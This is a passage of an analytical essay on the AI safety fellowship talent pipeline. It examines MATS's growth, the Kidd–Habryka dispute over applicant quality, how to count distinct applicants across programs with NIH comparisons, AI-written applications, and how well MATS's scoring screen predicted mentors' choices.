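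By 2026, large sums were available elsewhere in the field. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, its largest for AI safety, to the research organization formed when Timaeus merged with Resolution. At Kidd's price per fellow, the grant would pay for about 3,900 additional MATS fellows. Resolution has offered MATS fellows a project to write a management playbook for researchers who are new to leading teams, so even an organization with this much money has to teach its researchers to manage.

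Staff may be the tighter limit now. In autumn 2026 MATS was recruiting research managers for January 2027 and planned to keep hiring on a rolling basis. Every extra group of fellows needs some of these managers' time, and 80,000 Hours describes the pool of candidates as too small. But an expanding organization would advertise these jobs anyway, so the advertisement alone doesn't show that a shortage of managers is limiting MATS.

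None of these is a good explanation for why MATS finished winter 2024–25 with 77 fellows instead of 80. Some of the mentors it chose took fewer fellows than it had offered them. MATS then offered more fellows to other mentors and turned to its waiting list, but three places were still unfilled. It could presumably have filled them by accepting lower-rated mentors from the dozens it had rejected. Either it didn't want to, or there was too little time left to bring in new mentors.

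The 27% needs the same caution as the acceptance rates for fellows. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted 44% of the people who offered to mentor but filled only 35% of the fellow places they had asked for. In January 2026 Kidd said that MATS had just launched its first open round of mentor applications, but he didn't say which cohort it was for. If the winter 2026 figure includes that round, part of the fall from 44% may be due to people who applied only because MATS had advertised. Kidd's growth figures also vary. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he put the growth of mentor applications at 2.2 times a year and that of fellows at 1.8, but in the interview he said 1.5 for mentors and 1.4 to 1.7 for fellows.

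Many people can be waiting to mentor for MATS while the organizations that hire its fellows are short of managers. A mentor gives each fellow perhaps an hour or two a week for twelve weeks, with help from a research manager, while a third party funds the stipend and MATS provides the housing. An employer who hires the same person has to pay a salary and possibly supervise them for years. A researcher could take three fellows for the summer and still have no room for any of them on the team in the autumn.

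## The dispute over whether the people applying are the ones the field needs

Employers with no time to train people turn away beginners who could have become useful. Some of them also say that the right people rarely apply, and an extra manager wouldn't solve that problem. A few critics argue that high pay and prestige now attract people who want a career in AI but have little interest in its dangers. If either view is right, more applicants like the current ones would add very little.

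### The people employers say they can't find

In 2025, 80,000 Hours and its co-founder Benjamin Todd asked leading figures in AI safety whom they expected to hire and which qualities were hardest to find. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarizes answers from 38 people who run organizations in the field. They had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Most fellowships instead train technical researchers. They also can't change an applicant's citizenship, so a long queue for a program in Berkeley does little for an employer in Brussels who needs a European citizen.

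The respondents were fairly relaxed about experience. Several thought that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant work experience, could learn enough about AI safety from a fellowship or a BlueDot course to get a job outside technical research. For policy roles, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty.

The summary, a newsletter for job hunters, doesn't include the number of leaders who named each quality, the organizations they ran or the number who declined to answer. The question is also flawed, because an employer who has to name the hardest quality to find will name one even if every vacancy fills within a month.

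BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports conversations with more than ten hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They had the most trouble finding people who can lead work without supervision and who care deeply about AI risk. A few impressive projects could substitute for years of experience. BlueDot illustrates this with profiles, such as one of an engineer who can turn vague requirements into a working system and help a junior colleague fix a difficult bug. Each profile combines what several organizations want, so it may not exactly match what any one of them is looking for.

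The wish for independent workers matches what MATS heard in its own interviews. These organizations look for conviction partly because they have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of big technology companies, so they want people with a motive other than pay. But money can't be the whole explanation, since Kidd says that even Anthropic, which prefers people who share its mission, particularly for its safety teams, has a hard time finding them.

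BlueDot concludes that the biggest barrier for capable people is a lack of context about AI safety, and recommends its own free 30-hour course, which it says employers view as a strong signal of motivation. The leaders who answered 80,000 Hours mentioned BlueDot's courses more often than any other program, which gives this some support. Still, a free course becomes a weaker signal once every applicant knows employers look for it.

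Each requirement like these reduces the share of applicants who qualify. Suppose that one applicant in five has a strong record, one in five can work independently and one in five has thought seriously about AI risk. If these qualities are unrelated, one applicant in 125 has all three, so an opening with 300 applicants attracts two or three suitable people. A hundred more applicants of the same kind would add less than one. If the employer taught people about AI risk instead of requiring prior thought about it, twelve of the 300 would be suitable. Fewer applicants would have all three qualities if experience and conviction tend not to go together, as employers report for senior operations jobs.

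This may be why generalist openings can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom fit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* presents that claim as anecdotal and gives no figures for specific openings. It attributes much of the problem to training, since few programs prepare generalists and research fellowships are unlikely to admit them. Organizers of university AI safety groups would be natural recruits, but most want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better. This pay gap would therefore increase applications to research fellowships while reducing the number of suitable candidates for operations jobs.

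### Empty places in crowded programs

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports unfilled places, which would be better evidence that suitable people are scarce. The post suggests that organizers of governance programs may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements.

The claim is hard to check because the dataset behind it does not seem to be public as of December 2026. The post's author, who had been in the field for four months, attributed the claim to original research and said in spring 2026 that the research would appear soon. Without the dataset, it is unclear which programs had empty places, how many they had, and whether the author separated rejected applicants from people who accepted a place and then withdrew.

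Even a place left empty on purpose doesn't show that the next applicant was useless. Each place takes a mentor's time and, at MATS's price in late 2025, cost about $40,800. Selectors who leave one empty have judged the next person to be worth less than that, and they may be wrong. The post itself warns that reviewers facing thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well.

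Programs may also want to keep the average value of their fellows' work high. In the earlier example of a fellowship with ten places, an eleventh fellow would raise the total value of the work but lower the average from 10 to 9.6. A program that advertises its placement rate to funders and applicants has a reason to leave that place empty, though the field would gain from filling it. This is a guess about motives, but the possibility makes empty places weaker evidence that suitable applicants are scarce.

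### Habryka's argument about who applies

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued that the applicants have changed, in the comments under Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, where the post appeared. Kidd had argued that rapid growth need not lower the field's quality, because grantmakers and selective programs could filter out weak candidates. Habryka replied that the filtering itself causes problems. He said that people who enter the field but don't get the money or places they think they deserve start to treat its selectors as opponents. Their efforts to get in make every sign of talent less reliable, and in the worst case organized groups try to weaken the field's judgment. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

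Habryka said that the reasoning in his essay *Paranoia* (2025) applies directly to program applications. The essay starts from the economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are defective and worth $4,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay about $7,000, the average. Owners of good cars who want at least $8,000 then withdraw, buyers notice that the remaining cars are worse, and the price falls until only defective cars are sold. Honest inspections would fix this, but dishonest sellers can become inspectors too.

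Employers use references, published papers and fellowships to judge applicants' ability. If applicants learn to get these without having that ability, employers have to rely on something else. Habryka describes people in this position ignoring whole channels of information, including the honest people who use them. An employer who stops reading applications from strangers and hires only through friends could be doing this, although it would look like a clique to the strangers.

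The comparison with cars is weak in one respect, because sellers of good cars leave the market when the price drops, but a fellowship doesn't cut its stipend when weaker applicants arrive. Strong applicants might still leave if the odds became too poor to justify 20 hours of essays, but Habryka offered no evidence that they have.

His account of how rejected people become opponents also fits fellowship applicants poorly. In *Tell people as early as possible it's not going to work out* (2025), he argues that a community's most intense enemies tend to be former members who invested a great deal before someone asked them to leave. An applicant whom MATS rejects after a two-hour form has invested very little. His account better fits someone who completes two fellowships, spends a year applying for jobs and finds none. Several readers doubted the essay's advice to identify poor fits early. One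 had seen communities dissolve over quarrels among people who fitted in well, usually including the leaders.

Kidd answered that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards, and that the bar had risen with every program for four years. He acknowledged that the pressure might come later, or might affect the whole field more than any one program. He thought the universities' problem was undesirable but not fatal, and that AI safety was still far from having it.

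Other commenters asked how much of a burden a large applicant pool is. One pointed out that filtering takes time from skilled people, and that harsher filtering loses more good candidates. Another observed that investment banks and trading firms also get many applicants who try to game the process, yet these firms seem to do fine. But a trading firm can correct a bad selection process much sooner, because it can see whether a new hire makes money, while an AI safety organization may never find out whether a researcher's work reduced any risk.

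### The argument over MATS's quality

Habryka was astonished when Kidd said the bar had risen. He thought the median MATS participant had obviously got worse over the last few cohorts, and he had assumed that MATS knew this and had accepted it in order to grow. He said half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, even by the end of a program. Recent participants might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones, but he considered them worse contributors to the field.

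Kidd disputed the "half" from personal experience and several trends. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% to 4.3%, while mentors' ratings of fellows, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a standardized programming test, had all risen consistently. He had no charts ready to show this. He conceded that a smaller share of each cohort were strong "Connectors", MATS's term for people who turn theoretical ideas into new lines of research, but thought their absolute number had generally grown with the program.

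None of this persuaded Habryka. He gave little weight to additional machine learning skill and said he didn't know CodeSignal well enough to interpret the scores. He found the mentors' ratings most interesting, but guessed that they had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted basically just machine learning skill. A fellow who would have disappointed a mentor in 2022 could then delight a different mentor in 2025. He asked whether MATS had plotted the ratings separately for each mentor, which would remove that effect. Kidd replied that this was basically correct, and that more and more mentors cared mainly about carrying out research well.

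Given that concession, rising ratings can't show that fellows have improved by Habryka's standard. In a 2026 analysis of its applicant pool, MATS also notes that changes in outcomes such as mentor evaluations and publications partly reflect both who applies and how it selects fellows.

Placement figures have a similar problem. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that MATS's alumni survey had a 46% response rate and no comparison group. Placement rates can also rise because employers are hiring more. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of alumni work on making AI more capable at frontier companies, which is reassuring if the worry is that MATS trains people for that work. But 22% of alumni do safety work at for-profit companies, where people who came for salary and status could be content.

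One participant who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 programs guessed that quality had fallen slightly. The 2023 cohort had more very impressive people, but also more very incompetent ones. Most of the 2025 cohort were very concerned about existential risk, but some seemed never to have thought about it. This is one person's impression of two cohorts, and it is milder than Habryka's account.

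One commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and wanted something like a summer internship, and that later, larger cohorts contain fewer of them because most have already applied. If this is right, the decline Habryka sees would have happened even if pay had stayed low and no applicant had tried to game anything.

### Why the falling acceptance rate fits both accounts

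Habryka argued that his account predicted a falling acceptance rate, because more people trying to get in puts more pressure on the selectors. But Kidd's account also predicts a falling rate, since a program that attracts more good people while adding places slowly will reject a larger share of them.

A made-up fellowship shows how far the two can diverge. It has 100 places, and its screen passes every suitable applicant and 5% of the unsuitable ones. It then picks fellows at random from those who passed.

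| Round | Applicants | Suitable | Unsuitable but pass | Acceptance rate | Suitable fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 300 | 90 | about 10 | 33% | 90 |
| Later, same mix of applicants | 2,300 | 690 | about 80 | 4.3% | 90 |
| Later, all the newcomers unsuitable | 2,300 | 90 | about 110 | 4.3% | 45 |
| As above, but the screen wrongly passes 10% | 2,300 | 90 | about 220 | 4.3% | 29 |

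In the second row, the program could do better than in its first year by ranking the 770 people who passed and taking the best, if it were able to rank them. In the last two rows, the cohort is much worse, although the program looks just as selective. The last row is closest to what Habryka fears, because applicants there have also learned how to pass. A screen that made few errors with 300 applicants can therefore fill a cohort with the wrong people when there are 2,300, even if nobody games it.

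The acceptance rate shows only that applications grew faster than places. Another commenter told Kidd that, without further assumptions, the rate was no evidence against a decline in quality, and Kidd agreed that it wasn't meant to be. He compared MATS with SPAR, which had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many, and said he would bet that their average research impact was significantly lower. Habryka accepted this and said that it would clearly be bad for MATS to take everyone. The comparison suggests that selection is better than no selection, which nobody had denied, but it can't show whether MATS selects better than it used to.

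### What makes a good entrant

MATS could test the factual part of the disagreement. The participant who had attended twice suggested a short exam without internet access, with questions such as why an AI system might develop a drive for power during training. If MATS gave the same exam to every cohort, it could check Habryka's claim about half the fellows and see whether that share was changing. Individual mentors' ratings over time would help test the other part of his claim.

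An exam could not settle how much such knowledge matters. Kidd thinks it is good that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and says that mentors Habryka admires also believe strategic judgment can be learned later, on the job. Habryka agrees that people can often learn it there, but he objects to recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential risk. He also thinks that large organizations' hiring needs push MATS toward producing good workers, when the field also needs people who can lead. He doesn't rely on mentors to correct this, because he thinks someone can do good research without knowing what matters most for the field.

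MATS's stated standard sounds closer to Habryka's. MATS advises applicants that it wants people with a genuine commitment to alignment, security and responsible governance, "not just a general career in AI", who already know the main arguments about AI risk. Any applicant can read that advice and write an essay to match, so it does little to reassure someone who worries about applicants gaming the process. Kidd also reported that MATS had repeatedly run strategy workshops and reading groups, with low engagement. One reader blamed the competition for funding after the program, but Kidd thought that pressure might not be so large, since 75% of all fellows in the latest program had received an extension.

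The two may move closer as AI takes over more of the running of experiments. Kidd expected mentors to start valuing strategic knowledge again once that happened, which is in line with what employers told MATS. Habryka said he had been thinking of people he would want to hire at Lightcone, and felt much less strongly about the field as a whole.

By these standards, Kidd and Habryka would value the same applicant differently. If a strong programmer who has never thought much about AI risk wins a place at MATS, then on Kidd's view they add the difference between their research and that of the applicant they displaced, which is probably small but positive. On Habryka's view, their contribution is negative if the displaced applicant cared more about the problem. Both would welcome a strong programmer who also cares about the problem, much the same combination that BlueDot's hiring managers said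 they couldn't find.

A MATS mentor in the same discussion looked for people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works, and wasn't convinced that concern about existential risk was a key quality in technical researchers. Most of the projects at a recent MATS poster session had seemed shallow to the mentor. The mentor partly blamed incentives, because a fellow's career benefits most from a project that outsiders can easily recognize as an achievement. For the latest cohort, the mentor had chosen people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole program.

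An applicant with no PhD or technical skills replied that such mentors had been incredibly difficult to find. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis, and the applicant had been unsure about applying at all. Some people who would suit the field by one of these standards may not apply, because the programs advertise for a different kind of researcher.

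## How many people are behind the applications

All sides in these disputes argue from application counts, which can overstate the number of applicants because one person can apply to several programs at once. The size of the overcount depends on how many programs a typical applicant applies to, and no program seems to have published that number.

Suppose ten fellowships each have 100 places and receive 2,500 applications, so each reports an acceptance rate of 4%. If every applicant applies to five programs, the 25,000 applications come from only 5,000 people, and the 1,000 places are enough for 20% of them.

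Some people do two fellowships in a year, which slightly lowers the share of applicants who get in somewhere. If 100 fellows do this, the 1,000 places go to 900 people, and the share is 18%.

The general formula is:

share of people placed = r × k / h

Here r is the number of places divided by the number of applications, k is the average number of applications per person, and h is the average number of places held by each person who gets at least one. In the example, r is 4%, k is 5 and h is 1,000/900, or about 1.11. The result depends heavily on k:

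| Applications per person (k) | People applying | Share who get a place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 12,500 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 8,333 | 10.8% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 18% |
| 7 | 3,571 | 25.2% |

About 24,000 people miss out in the first row and about 2,700 in the last, although every program reports 4% in both.

MATS's records allow a small test of the formula. In *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the applicant counts for the five overlapping research tracks add up to 3,465, but only 2,203 people applied. The offers add up to 186, but only 126 people received one. So k is about 1.57 and h about 1.48, and the two corrections nearly cancel, with 5.4% of track choices leading to an offer, compared with 5.7% of people. They wouldn't cancel across separate programs, because someone who applies to five programs can rarely take a place in all of them.

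### People who apply again

Some applicants also come back in later rounds. Of the 2,200 summer 2026 applicants who told MATS whether they had applied before, 567 (26%) said they had. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, at least one stream ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants.

Judging by MATS's own figures, the early screens don't seem to account for most of this gap, although MATS says they do. On the empirical track, 49% of returning applicants and 31% of first-timers reached the mentors, a ratio of about 1.6. Mentors then ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers, a ratio of nearly 1.8. By that stage the two groups had almost the same average score from the screens, so mentors apparently preferred returning applicants for reasons the score didn't reflect.

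Repeat applicants may have improved since their last attempt or learned how to write a better application, or perhaps the people who came close last time were the most likely to try again. MATS can't separate these explanations because its form recorded only whether people had applied before. It recommends also recording which round they had applied to and how far they got.

Adding up several rounds counts returning applicants more than once. MATS received 1,296 completed applications in the round before summer 2026, bringing the total for the two rounds to about 3,500. If all 567 returning applicants had applied in that previous round, about 2,900 people were behind those applications. If none had, the number was close to 3,500. Removing these repeats therefore lowers the two-round total by at most about 16%, much less than the reduction would be if everyone applied to five programs at once.

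### Offers, places and second fellowships

According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 of the 126 people offered places for summer 2026 had accepted. MATS doesn't report what the other 18 did, though some may have taken another fellowship or a job. Programs usually divide offers by applications, so the formula needs another factor for the share of offers accepted, which was 86% here. If the 4% in the example were a rate of offers, the 1,000 offers would fill about 860 places, and the 18% would fall to about 15%.

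The applicant mentioned earlier who applied to seven programs in one season received offers from SPAR, ERA and Astra. This person took part in SPAR, accepted the place at Astra and then turned down a final interview at LASR. The programs' statistics therefore count one person as seven applications, three offers and two places. Another applicant won over five MATS mentors for summer 2024 and then chose an opportunity outside MATS.

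The best evidence on second fellowships is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 current fellows and alumni of nine programs, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. Its data comes mostly from LinkedIn profiles. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, and 13 of them had done both.

That makes at least 799 fellowships for 647 people, or about 1.23 each. With h at 1.23, about 16% of the people in the example would be placed. If the same ratio applied within a single year, the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows expected to finish programs in 2026 would be about 1,600 to 2,000 different people, and competition for junior jobs would be somewhat weaker than it looked.

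The ratio could be too high or too low. It covers people's whole careers up to that point, so the average number of fellowships per person in a single year must be lower. But the dataset includes only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay thinks people are much less likely to list the less competitive ones, so the dataset probably undercounts part-time programs such as SPAR.

About 20% of ERA alumni did another fellowship afterward, compared with 7% of MATS alumni. The largest overlaps were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 alumni each. Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of alumni go on to another fellowship. One reader disagreed, arguing that some people need about three months of funding and mentorship to change careers and others need six.

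### What an application costs

The number of applications per person depends partly on how much work each one takes. The applicant with seven applications published the hours:

| Program | Forms and essays | Tests and interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Astra | 3 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| SPAR | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| LASR | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| ERA | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| CHAI internship | 1 | 2 | 3 |
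| MARS | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All seven | 36 | 24 | 60 |

CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and MARS is a mostly online mentorship program based in Cambridge. These are one applicant's estimates. The applicant gave a total of 4 hours for MARS, although the parts add up to 3, and the CHAI process was still under way.

Much of this work comes in the later stages of an application. The first forms for the six programs other than SPAR took 13 hours in total, or about a day and a half of work. Someone whom all six rejected at that stage would appear in the statistics as six rejected applicants. Counts of first forms therefore include many people who made a fairly small effort.

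Later applications take less time because applicants can reuse earlier work. The same applicant polished the answers to MATS's general form and pasted many of them into other applications, since most programs ask similar questions. Astra also accepted the coding-test score and references from the MATS application, so the applicant avoided two hours of testing and the referees weren't asked again.

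A small chance of success can justify the work of applying. Suppose an applicant values an hour at $30 and thinks a place would be worth $10,000 more to them than whatever else they would do. A four-hour application costs them $120, so it is worth submitting if their chance of getting in is above 1.2%. At a program that accepts 4%, many people with well below average chances should still apply, and the same reasoning holds for each additional program.

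Programs also encourage multiple applications. SPAR tells people to "Apply to lots of projects" and marks the ones with few applications so that people can find them. According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, people who applied to more streams had higher scores on average, but applying to extra streams made little difference once MATS took the scores into account. SPAR applicants who try six to ten projects may therefore get a place so often partly because they are stronger applicants.

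Applicants can't reuse their work from other parts of the process. In the seven-program example, answering the MATS mentors' own questions took 13 hours. Astra required seven hours of work tests and a five-hour research assessment, in which applicants formed hypotheses, ran experiments and prepared a 30-minute presentation. The summer 2024 applicant spent 31 hours on MATS alone and had nine interviews in one week.

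Deadlines also limit how many programs a person can try. One MATS fellow, who had applied to seven programs before getting in, complained that several second rounds often fall on the same weekend. Reading about ten mentors for 20 minutes each takes more than three hours before the applicant writes anything. The fellow warned that a program with a clashing deadline may lose its best applicants to a more prestigious one. These limits probably keep k lower in later rounds than in the first.

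### Applications written with AI

AI writing tools make the essays quicker to write, but they don't make the interviews quicker. MATS ran its summer 2026 applicants' written answers through Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of the 2,104 people with enough text to analyze, or 37%, had at least one answer that scored 0.9 or higher, where 1 means the tool is highly confident that AI wrote it.

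This count includes anyone with at least one flagged answer. Pangram flagged 22% of answers to the question that most people answered, about the reasons for their top choices. It flagged about half of the answers to the two technical governance questions, but only 7% to 12% of the writing samples, many of which people may have written before they applied. MATS also warns that the detector makes mistakes, especially with non-native English speakers who use AI only to edit.

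Applicants whose text Pangram flagged as AI-written did worse. On the most-answered question, streams ranked 5.1% of them, compared with 9.7% of those whose text looked human. But the AI score alone was a poor predictor of who was ranked. If we pick one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one has the lower AI score about 57% of the time, counting ties as half, while chance would give 50%. MATS can't tell whether reviewers penalized AI-written text or whether the people who relied on it were weaker anyway. It recommends a more explicit policy on AI use, which it expects to discourage the practice.

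None of this shows that AI increased the number of applications, because MATS doesn't report comparable figures for earlier rounds.

Since 25 September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each researcher, with exceptions such as training grants, according to Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals*. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) says that some researchers were submitting far more applications than NIH normally expects, possibly with the help of AI, and that this could put an unfair strain on its reviewers.

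### How NIH counts applications and people

NIH also publishes rates both per application and per person, which the fellowships lack. *Analyses of Demographic-Specific Funding Rates for Type 1 Research Project Grant* (Lauer and Roychowdhury, 2024) defines the success rate as the number of awards divided by the number of applications, leaving out any application that the researcher resubmitted later in the same year. It defines the funding rate as the number of people who won at least one grant divided by the number who applied.

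| What NIH counts | Fiscal year | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for research project grants | 2023 | 21.3% |
| People applying for new research project grants | 2023 | 28.9% |
| People applying for research project grants over five years | 2019–2023 | 40.5% |
| Applications for R01-equivalent grants | 2025 | 13.0% |
| People applying for new R01-equivalent grants | 2025 | 16.7% |

Most of NIH's research project grants are R01-equivalent grants. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives the two rates per application. The last row adds up NIH's (2026) figures for four career stages, in which a total of 5,885 of 35,214 people won a grant.

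The success rate is higher per person than per application mainly because researchers submitted an average of about 1.6 new applications each in 2023. The rate per person was only about 1.4 times the rate per application, partly because the rate per application also includes renewals of existing grants, which succeed more often. About 43% of the people who applied for a renewal in 2023 got one. The rate for new applications alone would presumably be lower, which would widen the gap.

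Shared grants also raise the number of people who succeed. In 2025, 5,885 people won new R01-equivalent grants, but NIH made only 5,471 R01-equivalent awards, including renewals, so some grants must have gone to more than one researcher. A fellowship place goes to one person, so the fellowship formula doesn't need this correction.

The five-year rate counts each person once, however many times they applied. *How Many Researchers* (Lauer, 2024) found that 37,543 of 92,691 people had succeeded. The people rejected in one year often include some who succeed in another, which a yearly rate can't show. MATS's returning applicants suggest that something similar happens with fellowships, but nobody has published a five-year rate for those.

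Applications for R01-equivalent grants from the NIH rose by 12% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, while the number of people applying for new ones rose by 8%. The comparison is rough because the applications include renewals, but it suggests that about two thirds of the growth came from more applicants and the rest from more applications per person. The NIH's limit of six applications per person a year took effect only days before the 2025 fiscal year ended, so it can't have affected these figures much.

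NIH's success rate per application fell from 21.3% to 13.0% in two years. Applications rose by 21% and awards fell by 26%, partly because NIH paid for more grants in full at the start instead of year by year. So a success rate can drop sharply because of how a funder spends its money, even if the applications are as good as before.

Fellowship applicants probably submit more applications each than the NIH figure of 1.6, because a two-hour form takes much less work than a grant proposal. The two people described above who applied to seven programs are poor evidence of the typical number, though, because people who apply widely are more likely to write about it.

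### How to count the people

Nobody has published how many distinct people apply to AI safety fellowships in a year, how many get at least one offer, or how many take a place. But programs hold most of the information needed to work this out. MATS matches each person's records across its forms and rounds, and found 24 duplicates among its summer 2025 applications and 7 a year later. Some organizations are also building a shared database of applicants, though it wasn't public as of September 2026.

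Programs could count the people who applied without showing each other applicants' names. Each program could convert its applicants' email addresses into codes, using the same secret key, and send only the codes to a neutral party. The same address would always produce the same code, so the neutral party could count each person once. If one program had 2,203 applicants, another had 1,000, and 500 codes matched, the total would be 2,703 people. The same method could count the people who received offers and the people who accepted places.

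People who use several email addresses would make the total too high. Programs would also have to check that data protection law and their own promises to applicants allow the exchange. Even good records can be hard to interpret. MATS reports 804 people reaching the stage where they apply to streams in one analysis and 1,059 in another, and doesn't explain the difference.

A simpler method is to ask on every form how many programs the person is applying to that year. However, averaging the answers would overstate the number of programs per person. Suppose 100 people apply to one program each and another 100 apply to nine each. The programs receive 1,000 applications from 200 people, an average of five per person. But 900 of the forms come from the people who applied to nine, so the average answer is 8.2. Dividing 1,000 by 8.2 gives about 122 people instead of 200.

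The solution is to count each form as one divided by its answer. The 100 forms with the answer "one" then count as 100 people, and the 900 with the answer "nine" also count as 100, which gives the correct total of 200. The programs would have to agree on the wording, because an applicant who answers "three" may or may not be counting a part-time program they applied to in January.

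## How good the rejected applicants are

The best evidence on how many rejected applicants could have done the work comes from MATS's summer 2026 round, in which 2,077 of the 2,203 applicants got no offer. The first screen and the scored screen removed about two thirds of them. Another 30% reached the streams, but no mentor ranked them. The remaining 3% are the 63 people on the waiting list.

### How MATS scored applicants

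MATS's records are most detailed for the empirical track, which 1,683 people chose. MATS combined the language models' grades for these applicants into one number from 0 to 4. The formula comes from MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Relevance is 1 if an applicant's research experience directly matched the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it came from an adjacent area and 0.60 if it came from a distant one.

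The relevance factor can decide an application. A researcher with a top grade of 4 gets 2.0 points for research in a directly relevant field, but only 1.2 in a distant one. That 0.8-point loss is bigger than the gap between the average scores of applicants who reached the mentors (2.46) and those who didn't (1.78). An accomplished physicist could fall below the cutoff mainly because of their subject. This may be sensible for a twelve-week program, but it means a low score doesn't necessarily indicate low ability.

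### Whom the mentors picked

The table sorts the empirical applicants into fifths by score. The last column follows from MATS's other figures.

| Fifth by score | Applicants | Reached the mentors | Ranked by a mentor | Ranked, among those who reached the mentors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 336 | 16.4% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second lowest | 337 | 29.7% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Middle | 337 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 10% |
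| Second highest | 335 | 57.9% | 8.4% | 14% |
| Highest | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

The pool varies widely. Mentors ranked 97 people from the top fifth and only 22 from the bottom three fifths, which had three times as many applicants. Much of this gap comes from the screen, because mentors couldn't rank people they never saw. Among applicants who reached them, mentors ranked the top fifth about five times as often as the bottom fifth, compared with 32 times as often in the whole pool. But the low scorers who got through weren't typical, since some had probably qualified through another track and MATS let others in by special routes.

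MATS uses a statistic called AUC to measure how well the score matched the mentors' choices. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.82 for the whole pool but 0.68 among the people who reached the mentors. The whole-pool figure is higher because the screen had already removed more than half of the unranked people for their low scores, and an applicant whom mentors ranked outscored those people about 93% of the time. The 0.68 is the better guide to how informative the score is about people near the cutoff, and it is fairly modest.

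Mentors also valued things that the score leaves out. At the stream stage, 393 applicants did an exercise judging a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the exercise predicted mentors' choices about as well as the score did for the same people (AUC 0.63 against 0.62), yet the two were almost uncorrelated. Mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the exercise and 12% of those who fell below them. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the exercise to the score raised the AUC by 0.045, with a margin of error that just included zero. The exercise therefore probably measures something real that a resume doesn't show, and the scored screen removed hundreds of people without testing them for it.

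The weights in the formula are also open to question, since MATS hadn't derived them from data. Fitting them to the mentors' choices raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* But the fitted version gave no weight to machine learning engineering, which makes up half of the technical grade.

Individual streams' rankings differ from the score even more. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked at least five people. The correlation between a stream's own ranking and the score ran from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of +0.20. Correlations over lists of five to ten people can vary this much by chance, so the extremes mean little. The low median suggests that the score was not much help in ranking the strongest applicants.

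### Low scorers whom mentors saw anyway

MATS sent some applicants to mentors even though they hadn't passed the scored screen in the normal way. Their results, reported in MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, are the closest thing to a test of whether mentors would have wanted the applicants the screen rejected.

The largest group was the 118 people whom a language model had recommended for a particular stream, leaving out those recommended only to Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who runs his own selection process. Mentors ranked 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. At the 11% rate, mentors would also have ranked 98 of the 892 empirical applicants who never reached them, in addition to the 147 they did rank. The true number is probably much lower, because the language model picked the 118 for their apparent fit and they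 had higher scores on average than the 892 (2.25 against 1.78). But even at a third of that rate, the screen would have removed more than 30 people whom some mentor would have taken.

MATS also advanced 14 people for coding-test results in the top 10%, and mentors ranked five of them (36%). MATS compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced normally, none of whom a mentor ranked. That group averaged 0.06 out of 4, so most of them had probably qualified through another track. Mentors ranked 19% of everyone at that stage, which is a fairer comparison, and with only 14 people the difference could be luck.

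Of the 23 Nanda trainees in the applicant pool, nine passed the scored screen, and mentors ranked five of them (56%). Mentors also ranked eight of the 14 who failed it (57%). Most of those choices came through Nanda's own process, so they largely reflect his opinion of people he had already worked with. They can't be generalized to other rejected applicants, but they show that someone who knows an applicant's work can disagree with a score based on their paperwork.

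### Errors in MATS's analysis

MATS draws a much harsher conclusion about low scorers in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* The analysis divides 575 of the empirical applicants who reached the mentors into tenths by score.

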